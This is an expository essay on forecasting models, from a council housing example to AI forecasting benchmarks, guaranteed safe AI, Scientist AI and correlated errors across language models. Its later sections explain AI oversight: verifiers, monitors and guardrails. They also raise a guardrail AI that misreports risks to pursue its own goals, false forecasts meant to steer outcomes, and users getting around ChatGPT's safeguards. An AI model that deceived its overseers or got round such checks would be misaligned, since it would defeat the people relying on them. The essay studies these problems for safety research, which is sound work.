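To answer the council's question, a computer runs the program many times. Each run fixes the increase in homes at 10%, overriding the rule that builders follow demand, and draws anything uncertain at random. The computer then repeats each run with the same draws but no building. The difference between the paired results is the effect of the plan.

To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the only uncertainty is which model is right, and ignore the random variation in rents. Out of 1,000 runs, about 730 use model A and 270 use model B. The average fall is

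0.73 × 10 + 0.27 × 2 = 7.8%

This looks safely above the target, but 27% of the runs miss it. A million runs would make these figures more precise but would not correct the 73% if it is wrong.

Suppose the roads and school for the new homes cost £10 million, and the plan is worth £15 million to the town if it meets the target and nothing if it doesn't. The expected gain is 0.73 × £15 million − £10 million, or about £1 million, with a 27% chance of losing the whole £10 million. A councillor who looks only at the average forecast fall in rents will expect to gain £5 million, because the average meets the target. The average would be enough for a council that didn't mind risk if the benefit rose steadily with the fall in rents, but here the town gets no benefit unless rents fall by at least 5%.

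### What a second pilot is worth

Before committing to the plan, the council could add 5% more homes in a second district. The plan is worth its cost only if model A's probability is above 10/15, or two-thirds. If rents vary as much as in the first pilot, a rent gap of more than 2.7% between this district and comparable ones would keep the probability above two-thirds. With a smaller gap, the council would drop the plan.

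If model A is right, the second pilot has an 88% chance of leading the council to go ahead. If model B is right, it has a 20% chance of doing so. The expected gain becomes

0.73 × 0.88 × £5m − 0.27 × 0.20 × £10m = £2.7m

This is £1.7 million more than without the pilot, so the council should be willing to pay up to that much for it, including the cost of the delay.

A pilot has value only if its result might change the decision. If the roads and school cost £1 million instead of £10 million, the council would go ahead after almost any result, and the pilot would be worth only about £30,000. Another pilot at 5% also wouldn't test the assumption in both models that the effect stays proportional at 10%.

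### Which assumptions drive the answer

Sensitivity analysis means varying the assumptions and seeing how much the answer changes. Some assumptions also affect how well each model fits the first pilot, so the council has to recalculate model A's probability whenever it varies one of them.

| Change | Average fall in rents | Chance of meeting the target | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.8% | 73% | +£1.0m |
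| In model A, each 1% of homes takes off 0.6% | 4.9% | 73% | +£1.0m |
| In model B, each 1% of homes takes off 0.4% | 7.6% | 59% | −£1.1m |
| Rents vary twice as much between similar districts | 6.5% | 56% | −£1.6m |

Weakening the effect in model A changes the average most but does not change the decision, because a 6% fall still meets the target. Changing the assumption about random variation between districts affects the average less but turns an expected gain into a loss. The council can check that assumption in old rent records, which would cost far less than a second pilot.

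Changing one assumption at a time can miss the effect of changing several together. Suppose builders complete only 8% of the homes. Model A still predicts an 8% fall, so the chance of meeting the target stays at 73%. But if each 1% of homes also produces a fall of only 0.6%, the total fall is 4.8% and the chance drops to zero. Modellers therefore also draw every uncertain number from a range in each run, and measure how much each number contributes to the spread in the results. Someone still has to choose the ranges, and a range that is too narrow will make an important assumption seem unimportant.

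### Errors in long simulations

Simulating a plan that takes twenty years to carry out requires many steps. If each of twenty steps is right 95% of the time, and the mistakes are independent, all twenty are right only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). This figure matters when one mistake spoils the result, as a wrong turn can spoil a route.

Errors in a quantity such as rents, by contrast, can partly cancel out. If the model misjudges each year's rent change by about 1 point, independently and without bias, the typical error after twenty years is √20, or about 4.5 points. If its estimate is 1 point too high every year, the error is 20 points. Averaging over 100 districts makes independent errors ten times smaller but does not reduce an error that all the districts share.

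Feedback can limit errors or amplify them. Suppose high rents attract builders, and this closes half of any gap between rents and their usual level each year. Old errors then fade, and the typical error never exceeds 1.2 points. In a reinforcing loop that enlarges a gap by 10% a year, a 1-point error grows to 6.7 points after twenty years. So if a model has the wrong feedback, its estimates of how reliable its long forecasts are will also be wrong. The council can avoid much of this buildup of error by measuring rents every year and restarting the simulation from the real figure, but it has to choose the size of the new school before it has those measurements.

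### When people adapt to the policy

All these calculations change how much gets built and assume that people otherwise behave as before. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas argued that this assumption often fails for economic policy. People act partly on what they expect the government to do, so a relation estimated under one policy can change under another.

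The usual example is inflation. In past data, unemployment tended to be lower when inflation was higher, which suggested that a government could reduce unemployment by accepting higher inflation. But if it keeps inflation high on purpose, workers and firms come to expect this and allow for it in wages and prices, so unemployment may not fall.

In the town, builders and landlords treated the pilot as a one-off. If the council adopts 10% as a lasting policy, investors who expect lower rents may cancel homes they would otherwise have built. Suppose investors cancel six homes for every ten the plan adds. The town then gains only 4%, and even model A predicts the plan will miss its target. Further pilots would not reveal the problem if everyone expected them to be temporary. People may also react to the council's published forecast.

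Lucas wanted economists to model people's aims and constraints, which he thought more stable, and to work out from these how people would behave under each policy. This is hard because the modeller has to know what investors want and how they form expectations. His argument also doesn't establish how much any particular relation will change. If a policy is small or hardly anyone notices it, the old relation may hold well enough.

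### Simulated residents

Language models offer another way to represent people who adapt. In an ordinary agent-based simulation, someone has to write a rule for how landlords behave. With language-model agents, the council could describe the new policy to a simulated landlord and ask what he would do. It is hard to know whether real landlords would do the same.

Some comparisons with real people are encouraging. In 2024, Joon Sung Park and colleagues reported interviewing 1,052 Americans for about two hours each. They gave each transcript to a language model, which answered survey questions in the interviewee's place. The model reproduced the participants' answers to the General Social Survey 85% as accurately as the participants reproduced their own answers two weeks later.

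The results were worse when the model had less information about each person. James Bisbee and colleagues, also in 2024, gave ChatGPT short descriptions of people's demographics and politics and asked how warmly those people would feel towards various groups. The average answers were close to those in a large American election survey, but they varied too little, and the relations between people's characteristics and opinions often differed from those in the survey. Rewording the prompt or repeating the exercise three months later changed the results. A simulation like this could predict the average landlord's response correctly but miss the few who would sell if rents fell.

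Both comparisons concern what people think now, but the council needs to know how they would respond to a change. Luke Hewitt and colleagues (2024) came closer by having GPT-4 predict the results of 70 American survey experiments. The predicted effects correlated at 0.85 with the real ones, although GPT-4 tended to exaggerate their size. However, these experiments mostly measured how people's answers changed after they read something, and it is much easier for people to change an answer than to change where they live or invest.

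The agents in these studies did not interact, so they did not form a society. In EconAgent, a simulation from 2024, language-model agents work, spend and save in a shared economy. It reproduced broad regularities, such as unemployment falling when output grows, but economics textbooks describe these, so the models may have learned them from text. *SocietyBench* (2026) tests forecasts of how social situations develop, and reports that models are better at rejecting events that did not happen than at confirming events that did. A system with this bias may do well when little happens but miss the change that a policy was meant to cause.

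None of these studies predicted how people would respond to a new local policy and then checked the prediction against what people did. The council could run such a test with its first pilot. It would give the agents only information from before the pilot, then compare the simulated rents, moves and cancelled projects with the real ones, including how much households differed from one another.

### Whether explicit models improve forecasts

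Forecasts of news events provide more evidence, because the outcomes are known within months. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, reports that several AI systems are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. In September, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament, for the first time.

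How these systems compare with people is disputed. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024, a limitation the institute mentions. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' forecasts, has an interest in the answer. On questions from prediction markets, the systems also receive the current market price. In a pseudonymous forum post, *The copier line*, Dominus (2026) calculates that none of 527 forecasters on the benchmark had beaten that price after a correction for the number of tests.

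The council instead wants to know whether an AI system forecasts better when it breaks a question down or builds a model than when it answers directly. Many systems do break questions down. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a system from FutureSearch gives a 7% chance that respiratory infections in the US will halve by 2040. It reasons that the science, the project's timetable and public adoption would all have to go well. Such reasoning can go wrong when the steps are related. Four steps that each have a 50% chance of success have about a 6% chance of all succeeding if they are independent, but up to a 50% chance if success in one brings success in the others.

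The top system on ForecastBench, from Cassi AI, also generates subquestions. It searches for recent information and combines several language models as well, so its rank does not show which of these methods helped. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, it is unclear whether such additions give AI forecasters their edge. The bot that won the Metaculus Cup, which its developer built in less than 150 hours, beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

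*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher et al., 2026) tested decomposition more directly. An AI agent wrote three to five subquestions for each of 500 questions, and GPT-5 researched and forecast the subquestions. Gemini 3 Pro then made the final forecasts with and without this material. The researchers scored forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

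The score improved from 0.141 to 0.132 with subquestions. The version with subquestions scored better in 94.4% of repeated resamplings of the questions, so the gain could be due to luck. All of the gain came from better calibration, meaning that events given a 70% chance, for example, happened closer to 70% of the time. The forecasts became slightly worse at separating events that happened from events that did not. The version with subquestions also drew on more research, some of it from two days later, which alone might explain the gain.

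*CHAIN* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system closer to an explicit model. A language model extracts causal links from documents, marking each as causing, enabling or preventing something, and the software traces chains of links that lead to the event in question. Old evidence counts for less if it is only distantly connected to the event. If two chains share most of their links, the software keeps only the stronger one, to avoid counting the same fact twice. It then combines the remaining chains on each side of the question using a rule called noisy-OR. For example, two chains with strengths of 0.5 and 0.4 give 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7. Finally, the software blends the result with the language model's own estimate.

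On four sets of questions, this improved GPT-4o-mini's average Brier score from 0.269 to 0.188. The first figure is worse than always answering 50%, so the baseline was weak. With DeepSeek-V3, the score was 0.179, compared with 0.244 for direct answers and 0.212 for the best of the other methods. Both language models are old. Removing parts of the scoring procedure generally made the forecasts worse. Relying too heavily on the causal graph's own estimate also made them worse. Liu and colleagues did not test removing only the graph.

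Telling a language model to use Bayesian reasoning does not seem to improve its forecasts. In one experiment in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025), only two kinds of instruction made a significant difference to accuracy. Both lowered it, and one of them asked for Bayesian reasoning. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), which summarizes eleven analyses by the tournament organizer Metaculus, also reports that "Bayesian" prompts did worse. These results do not count against programs that compute Bayes' rule, because a language model that imitates the rule in words may get the arithmetic or the inputs wrong.

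According to the same summary, the best five bots in an autumn 2025 tournament scored 5 to 11 points more per question than the bare language model, about the same gain as nine months of progress in the models themselves. Among the prizewinners, 40% of the top 15 rigorously calculated base rates (how often similar events have happened before), compared with 7% of the bottom half. Better developers may do more of everything, so this doesn't show that calculating base rates caused the difference.

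An existing numerical model can also supply the initial forecast. *Beyond Naïve Prompting* (2025) has a language model correct a probabilistic forecast using written context, and reports accuracy gains of up to 50%. The council could adjust its rent forecast this way after news of a factory closure. It should record the adjustment separately, because the adjustment does not follow from the model's equations.

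None of these studies isolates the contribution of an explicit model. That would require comparing results with and without a written model, using the same language model, documents and amount of computation. Murphy's tests on simulated neurons came closer, but did not give both sides the same amount of computation.

Most tournament questions also ask only what will happen. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year earlier that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how likely a stock market crash is if the Democrats win an election. Even a perfect answer to a conditional question may not show what the condition causes, since a bad economy might help the Democrats win and then continue after the election.

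One proposed solution is to have the AI forecast many combinations of conditions, more than people could manage, and compare those that differ only in who wins. This applies Pearl's correction for common causes to forecasts instead of data, so it fails if an important common cause is missing. According to Astral Codex Ten, at least one company tries something like this, but there is no known study of how well it works. To test causal forecasts, the institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what follows, which they can't do with a real town.

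### Planning or experimenting

Elicit's *Planning is unsolved*, from May 2026, argues that language models still help people surprisingly little with planning. In its example, a model told about a choice between two drug trial designs may make useful comments, but it does not seem to have formed an "internally coherent model of the situation". A coding system can run its program and find out within seconds whether it works, but someone planning a drug trial may wait years for a result, and a good plan can still fail through bad luck. Elicit therefore wants software to check the process behind a plan, including whether it considered the relevant evidence.

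Elicit also wants language models to generate many ways a trial might unfold, varying the rates of enrolment and dropout, the strength of the effect and competitors' results. A second language model would then look for futures in which the plan fails. Elicit shows this in an internal version of its software but gives no evidence that it leads to better trials. The generated futures depend on what a language model treats as plausible, so how often an outcome appears among them is not a reliable probability unless someone compares the futures with past trials.

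A search for the best plan, like a search for the best program, tends to pick one that the model overrates. Suppose 100 plans are equally good, and a model misjudges each one independently by about 2 points. The highest-scoring plan will look about 5 points better than it is. In the talk that Elicit published, Stuhlmüller's long-term aim is "something like AlphaGo or AlphaZero for scenario planning". Those systems were given the exact rules of their games, so their searches could not exploit errors in the rules.

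Nathan Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution, suggested to Elicit's founders that cheap experiments might replace much of this planning. He said that AI has made programming cheap, so a software company could build every feature it is considering and see which ones succeed, instead of debating them first. A drug company might run ten or a hundred times as many trials. Byun replied that users have limited attention and that bad features leave a bad impression. She added that a company that keeps improving whatever worked first may never find something much better. She would like both more trials and better simulations. Stuhlmüller pointed out that a patient can usually join only one or two trials, however many there are, and Labenz agreed that this makes drug trials different from software launches.

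Labenz's argument is strong where a trial is cheap, quick and reversible, as with many software features. In those cases, a team will often learn more from an hour on a trial than from an hour on a simulation. The argument is much weaker for a patient choosing a cancer treatment, or for a government that has one chance to respond to a crisis.

The town is in between. It can try building in one district first. The second pilot was worth up to £1.7 million because it could prevent a £10 million mistake, but the council needed a model to work that out and to see that old rent records might be a better place to start. The council also can't learn from a single district what happens when the whole town builds and investors expect it to continue. It could permit a few per cent at a time and stop if rents don't respond, though it can't take back the homes it has already allowed.

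## Basing safety guarantees for AI on a world model

An AI system that controls a power grid could cause a blackout within seconds, so its operator needs strong evidence beforehand that it won't. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes to get that evidence from an explicit world model.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone is too weak to guarantee safety. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, yet users found ways around its safety precautions within a day of its release. Good test results also apply only to conditions like those tested. Dalrymple and colleagues would rather follow the example of civil engineering. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but a better theory of structures later cut failures to less than 0.4% per decade.

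### A guarantee for a small power grid

Their proposal, guaranteed safe AI, has three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification within the model, or an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't

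Finding a proof can be very hard, but a program of a few hundred lines can check one. People therefore need to trust only the checker, even if an untrusted AI system found the proof.

Suppose the town's new homes share a local grid with a battery, and an AI system decides every second how much power the battery gives out or takes in. (The grid is invented, and much simpler than a real one.) The grid's frequency falls when people use more electricity than the generators supply, and rises when they use less. Let x be the difference between the frequency and its target of 50 hertz, u the battery's output in megawatts (negative when it charges), and w the surplus of generation over demand before the battery acts. The world model is

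next x = x + 0.1 × (u + w), with w anywhere from −2 to 2

The model allows any surplus or shortage w in that range, in any order, and assigns no probabilities, so nobody has to predict when residents will switch on their kettles. The specification requires x to stay between −0.5 and 0.5.

The verifier checks each action before the battery carries it out. Since w can move the frequency by at most 0.2 hertz, an action is safe if x + 0.1u lies between −0.3 and 0.3. For example, when the frequency is 0.4 hertz too high, the battery must take in between 1 and 7 megawatts. The AI system can choose any amount in that range, perhaps to charge when electricity is cheap. If it proposes an amount outside the range, a simple backup controller sets u = −5x instead. This makes x + 0.1u equal to 0.5x, which is at most 0.25 in size, so the backup's action is always safe. In this model, a frequency that starts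 within the limits therefore always stays within them.

The verifier never has to analyse the neural network. This matters because even a small language model has far too many weights for verification tools to handle, as the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* argues.

### What the guarantee covers

The model leaves out the battery's charge, which is a structural error. Suppose a full battery holds 4 megawatt-hours, and on a windless evening the grid is 2 megawatts short. Under the backup controller, the frequency settles 0.4 hertz below its target while the battery supplies the missing 2 megawatts. After two hours the battery is empty, and within a second the frequency drops another 0.2 hertz and breaks the limit, even though every step of the proof is correct.

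The operator can add the charge to the model, but then no controller can meet the specification if a shortage can last indefinitely. The operator has to assume a limit on how long a shortage can last or include a way to reduce demand, such as switching off car chargers.

A proof therefore limits the risk only if the model is adequate. Suppose the verifier shows that harm has a probability of at most one in a million when the model is adequate, and there is a 1% chance that it isn't. An inadequate model might make harm certain, so the total risk is at most

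0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 1 = 1.0001%

Improving the proof to one in a billion would lower this limit by less than 0.0001 percentage points, whereas halving the chance that the model is inadequate would halve the limit. The verifier can't calculate that chance, so it has to be estimated by testing the model against the world. Such testing can't establish that a model of an open system is true, as Oreskes and her colleagues argued.

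The guarantee weakens the longer the system runs. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, the system meets its specification with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a million and each step lasts a second, the guaranteed probability is 92% for a day and practically zero for a year. The grid may well run safely all year, but the proof gives no reason to expect it. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving a system for a limited period, after which it shuts down or moves to a safe mode unless the verifier approves it again.

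### Modelling people and living things

A battery is much easier to model than a person, a living cell or the open internet, and critics doubt that anyone can model those three well enough for a useful proof. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a bacterium that biologists had stripped down to its essential genes. A human body has trillions of much more complicated cells. Yet the possible applications that Dalrymple and colleagues list include a system that checks whether a DNA sequence could be used to harm people. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated* says a similar proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro would take a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

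One reply is to use models that deliberately allow too many outcomes, as the grid model does with w. A model of a person could list everything the person might do, and the verifier would have to show that the system is safe in every case. This avoids predicting behaviour but makes safety harder to prove. If w can range from −3 to 3 megawatts, the backup controller can let the frequency drift by 0.25 + 0.3 = 0.55 hertz, and the proof fails. The operator would need a stronger response from the battery. If a chatbot gives advice, a model that allows every possible reaction includes a harmful reaction to almost any advice, so the verifier could approve hardly anything.

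Another reply is to use a set of models. If the operator doesn't know whether a megawatt moves the frequency by 0.1 or 0.15 hertz, the verifier can require each action to be safe under both models. When the frequency is 0.4 hertz too high, the battery must then absorb 1.3 to 4 megawatts, instead of 1 to 7. But if both models leave out the battery's charge, using two doesn't help prevent the blackout.

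Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, accurate world models must be possible. This doesn't follow as directly as they suggest, because a dangerous system needs to predict only the results of the plan it chooses, whereas a guarantee has to cover everything the system might do. The system's knowledge might also be in an implicit world model that nobody can audit. They argue more convincingly that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, which an explicit model at least makes visible.

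How to build such models is still an open question. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that language models could write them as probabilistic programs for experts to audit, and cite WorldCoder as one early example. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn a model they can formally analyse, and correct it as they act. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists world models with formal guarantees as a research direction but calls them "challenging to construct".

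The most convincing reply is to restrict the claim to a narrow domain. A DNA synthesizer could come with a proof that it will refuse to make any sequence on a list of known pathogens. The proof is about matching sequences, so it needs no model of the human body, but it would not cover a dangerous sequence that isn't on the list.

### Specifications, hardware and monitoring

Even with an accurate model, the specification may leave out something important. For example, if it only requires the grid's frequency to stay within limits, the controller could satisfy it by disconnecting every home. The operator would notice that omission, but a specification for a general assistant would have to define "harm", which people disagree about. A measurable substitute for that definition may work in ordinary situations but fail once a capable system optimizes for it.

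Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using several specifications and having AI systems look for cases where two of them disagree, so that people can decide which is right. They also want specifications that a system can satisfy completely. For example, a controller would earn the full score by keeping the frequency within its limits, rather than a higher score for every improvement. These measures make mistakes easier to find, but neither helps if every specification omits the same thing.

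The proof also describes the equipment as designed, which may differ from the equipment in the substation. An electrician may have connected a sensor backwards, or an attacker may have replaced a part. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, warns that errors in observation, memory, execution and feedback can all lead to unsafe decisions, so a world model's predictive accuracy doesn't establish safety. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical behaviour of the hardware. They propose building systems from simple components that reveal tampering or failure. Someone still has to inspect the components and confirm that the proof applies to the installed equipment.

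They would also monitor the system in use and switch to a backup when the model proves wrong. If a new factory increases the shortage to 2.5 megawatts, which the grid model rules out, the monitor can detect this from one second's change in frequency. The backup controller can still keep the frequency within the limits, unless the AI system had already taken it to the edge of what the verifier allows. But if the battery runs out, the first sign that the model is wrong may be the frequency breaking the limit. Monitoring protects against errors that show up before they cause harm, if the backup doesn't depend on the same false assumption.

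*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that a verifier using a fixed, sound proof system cannot settle every case, however much computing power it has, because some cases contain more information than the proof system can describe. This objection is weaker in practice, since engineers can choose designs that are easy to verify, as with the grid's backup controller.

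### ARIA's change of plan

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is spending £59 million on these ideas through its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple launched. Innovate UK KTN's *Safeguarded AI* says the original aim was to combine scientific world models and mathematical proofs in a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would understand and reduce the risks of other AI agents. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reports that nine teams were to work on safety guarantees in the applications part of the programme.

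In November 2025, ARIA cancelled a planned £18 million award for machine learning research. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that AI had advanced faster than he expected. He now thought that AI companies would soon develop many of the capabilities the award was meant to pay for, and that ARIA would probably not have found a team worth funding. Nora Ammann later took over as director, and Dalrymple became technical adviser.

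*Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's new thesis for the programme from May 2026, says that the £18 million has gone to tools for modelling and verification. It also gives a second reason for the change. ARIA had hoped to build a consensus that developers should deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers, but timely international agreement on this has become less likely. A gatekeeper can't protect people from an AI system whose owner doesn't use one. So the programme now aims to make society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity.

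As part of this change, ARIA dropped the second round of funding for applications that control physical systems, although the existing projects will run to completion. According to its *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA is instead spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, whose targets include code that runs on millions of Android devices and software that contains AI agents.

The method suits software better than a power grid because a program is already a formal object, which can make the gap between it and its model much smaller. In an earlier American programme, HACMS, formally verified software withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board. The work needed for a proof has tended to grow quickly with the size of the software, and the new projects will test whether AI can reduce that work.

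### A common foundation for modelling languages

ARIA's most ambitious aim is a single mathematical foundation for the different languages in which people write models. A realistic grid model would need differential equations for the frequency, a list of states for on/off switches, and probabilities for the weather. It might also contain a neural network as the controller. Ammann wants people to be able to express all these languages in the foundation and combine the models written in them, so that a proof about the whole grid could draw on proofs about its parts. The foundation would have to represent both ordinary probabilities and Knightian uncertainty, where nobody can justify a probability, as with w in the grid model.

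For this, the programme hopes to use category theory, the mathematics behind CatColab, which ARIA partly funds. Ammann compares the goal to Edgar Codd's relational model of 1970, which became the basis of SQL databases. The programme also wants a database that stores models, specifications and proofs together, and can reject new claims that lack a valid proof. Many AI agents could work on copies of it in parallel, while people review the specifications and assumptions.

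These are aims for a programme that ends in late 2027. ARIA has funded more than 20 theory projects, which are together meant to produce a single, dissertation-length definition of the languages. Neither the thesis nor ARIA's programme page reports that this definition is finished, or that an AI system is controlling real equipment under such a guarantee. The more concrete results are preparatory. For example, one team interviewed more than 80 people who work in drug supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes. CatColab already works, but only as a tool for writing and analysing models.

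### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, who co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, has also proposed Scientist AI, a system that would estimate the risk of an action instead of proving it safe (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*). One part generates theories that could explain the available data. A separate inference machine uses the theories to answer questions, ideally by Bayesian model averaging, as the council did with models A and B. People supplied those models, whereas Scientist AI would generate its own. Because there are too many theories to add up one by one, a neural network would approximate the average.

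Bengio and colleagues want the system to help scientists, support research on safer superintelligent AI, and serve as a guardrail for AI agents. Suppose an agent proposes to switch off a generator. Theories with a combined probability of 98% predict no harm, and theories with the remaining 2% predict a 50% chance of a blackout. The estimated risk is 0.02 × 0.5 = 1%, so a guardrail with a limit of 0.1% would block the action. As with guaranteed safe AI, the estimate may be far too low if every theory leaves out the battery's charge.

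The guardrail would be of little use if it had goals of its own and misreported risks to achieve them. Richens and colleagues argued that a generally capable agent must contain a world model. Scientist AI relies on a system being able to have a good world model without being an agent. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues describe agency as a combination of intelligence, goal-directedness and the ability to affect the world, and want to increase intelligence while limiting the other two.

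Bengio and colleagues would train the system towards a fixed objective that doesn't depend on its interactions with the world. They would also ask it what would happen if it did not exist or its answers had no effect. Otherwise it might, for instance, publish an election forecast that changes the result. They expect more computing power to make the system more accurate and safer, because more computation should bring it closer to the single best solution to its training objective.

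In July 2026, LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio founded to develop the idea, published a mathematical argument for its safety, summarized in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026). The training data would distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so that the system learns to explain what people write instead of imitating it. Training would also reward hypotheses only for how well they explain the data, never for what happens after the system gives an answer, a property LawZero calls consequence invariance. A system trained this way has no incentive to bring about a result it prefers by giving a false forecast.

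LawZero's main result is that, under stated conditions, this training is extremely unlikely to produce a dangerous system. Serious harm would require coordinated dishonesty across many separate answers, and nothing in the training encourages that. The result is theoretical and doesn't show that a large neural network trained on real data would meet the conditions.

The main criticism is that people could easily turn such a system into an agent. *Formal Verification is Overrated* makes this point about AI tools in general. A few lines of code are enough to ask a tool which action would best achieve some goal, have a robot carry it out, report the result and ask again. LawZero's argument doesn't rule this out, because the goal comes from the user, not from training. In LawZero's design, separate code handles actions and a guardrail withholds answers it classifies as too risky, but this works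 only if the operator leaves the guardrail in place.

Bengio told the Guardian that the guardrail must also be "at least as smart" as the agents it monitors, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. He hoped that demonstrating the method would persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training at the scale this requires. In July 2026, NVIDIA donated computing resources, which LawZero (2026) says will be essential for training and evaluating the core components of Scientist AI at scale.

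## Relying on a single public model

If every powerful AI agent had to pass the same guardrail, a cause missing from the guardrail's theories would be missing from every safety check. Hundreds of councils that consulted one public housing model would run a similar risk, though with less at stake. (All the councils' numbers below are again invented.)

### The case for one model

Suppose 300 councils each build their own housing model. One uses advertised rents, another uses what existing tenants pay, and a third mixes the two. When their forecasts differ, nobody can easily tell whether the councils disagree about the effect of building or are measuring different things. A public model would give them common definitions, which would also let them pool their evidence. If one pilot district's estimate of the effect on rents has a typical error of 2 points, averaging twenty similar pilots reported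 in the same terms would cut the error to 2/√20, or about 0.45 points. The councils could also share the cost of specialists none could afford alone.

Critics benefit too, because they have one set of assumptions to examine. The Federal Reserve publishes the equations and code of FRB/US, one of its main models of the American economy, so an economist who doubts an equation can change it and rerun the model. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue similarly that if every firm ranks job applicants with the same algorithm, discrimination is easier to find and remove than if the result depends on many rankings and on the order in which firms hire.

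They also reject the best-known objection to a shared algorithm, that it shuts some people out of work altogether. An applicant whom one firm ranks second may be the next firm's first choice. As long as the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people end up without one, though they may be different people. This reply is weaker when the number of places isn't fixed. If every lender refuses anyone below a certain score, people with a wrongly low score can't borrow from anyone.

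### Averaging models that make the same mistakes

Councils might hope to protect themselves by averaging several models. Say that several models estimate what share of new homes newcomers will take, and that each is typically wrong by 10 percentage points. If n models have the same error variance s², and the errors of any two have a correlation of r, the average has an error variance of

s² × (r + (1 − r)/n)

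Adding models shrinks only the second term. The table gives the typical error of the average, in percentage points.

| Correlation r | 3 models | 10 models | 100 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.8 | 3.2 | 1.0 |
| 0.2 | 6.8 | 5.3 | 4.6 |
| 0.6 | 8.6 | 8.0 | 7.8 |

If the models' errors have a correlation of 0.6, even an unlimited number of models would leave an error of 7.7 points. The benefit of using more models therefore depends on how correlated their errors are. If councils have different companies' AI systems draft their models, that correlation depends partly on how similar the language models are.

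Language models make quite similar errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of four-option questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. That is a rate of agreement, so it can't serve as r in the formula. The researchers could calculate a correlation for ratings of how well a résumé fitted a job, and it was about 0.65. However, they treated human ratings as the truth, and any oddities in those ratings would make the models' errors look more alike. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even if they came from different companies.

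Newer models show the same pattern. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested language models on choosing the better of two answers. The errors of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 had an average correlation of 0.56, so by the formula, the three were equivalent to only 3/(1 + 2 × 0.56), or 1.4, independent judges. Weaker open models made different mistakes from the leading ones, but also more of them, and variety helps only if the added models are accurate enough. Adding five weak models to six strong ones doubled the number of effectively independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8, but the majority vote of all 11 was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone.

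A majority vote can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that got a question wrong usually chose the same wrong option, so they could outvote the models that were right.

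Forecasts are closer to what a council needs. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three older models on 568 yes-or-no questions. This figure is hard to interpret because every model's error is measured against the same outcome. Two people who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any misconception. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) tested ways of combining 15 models' forecasts. On questions settled after the models' training, the plain average had a Brier score of 0.313, worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. Weights fitted to earlier questions improved this to 0.241. The weights tended to be larger for models whose errors differed from the rest, and were almost unrelated to each model's own accuracy. The models had no access to news, so their low accuracy is weak evidence about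 forecasting systems that can search.

A council can't ensure that its AI systems err independently just by buying them from different companies. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) reports a small experiment in which a checker from a different model family shared as many errors with the original judge as a checker from the same family did. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), Tieman and Markou compressed the text of 38 models' answers to open-ended questions, separately and in pairs, to find a better predictor of shared errors. If two models' answers compress much better together than separately, their writing shares patterns, even if the answers mean different things. On ten unrelated tests, the pairs with the fewest shared patterns had about half as many shared errors, after correction for chance,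 as the pairs with the most. Similarity of meaning alone didn't predict shared errors.

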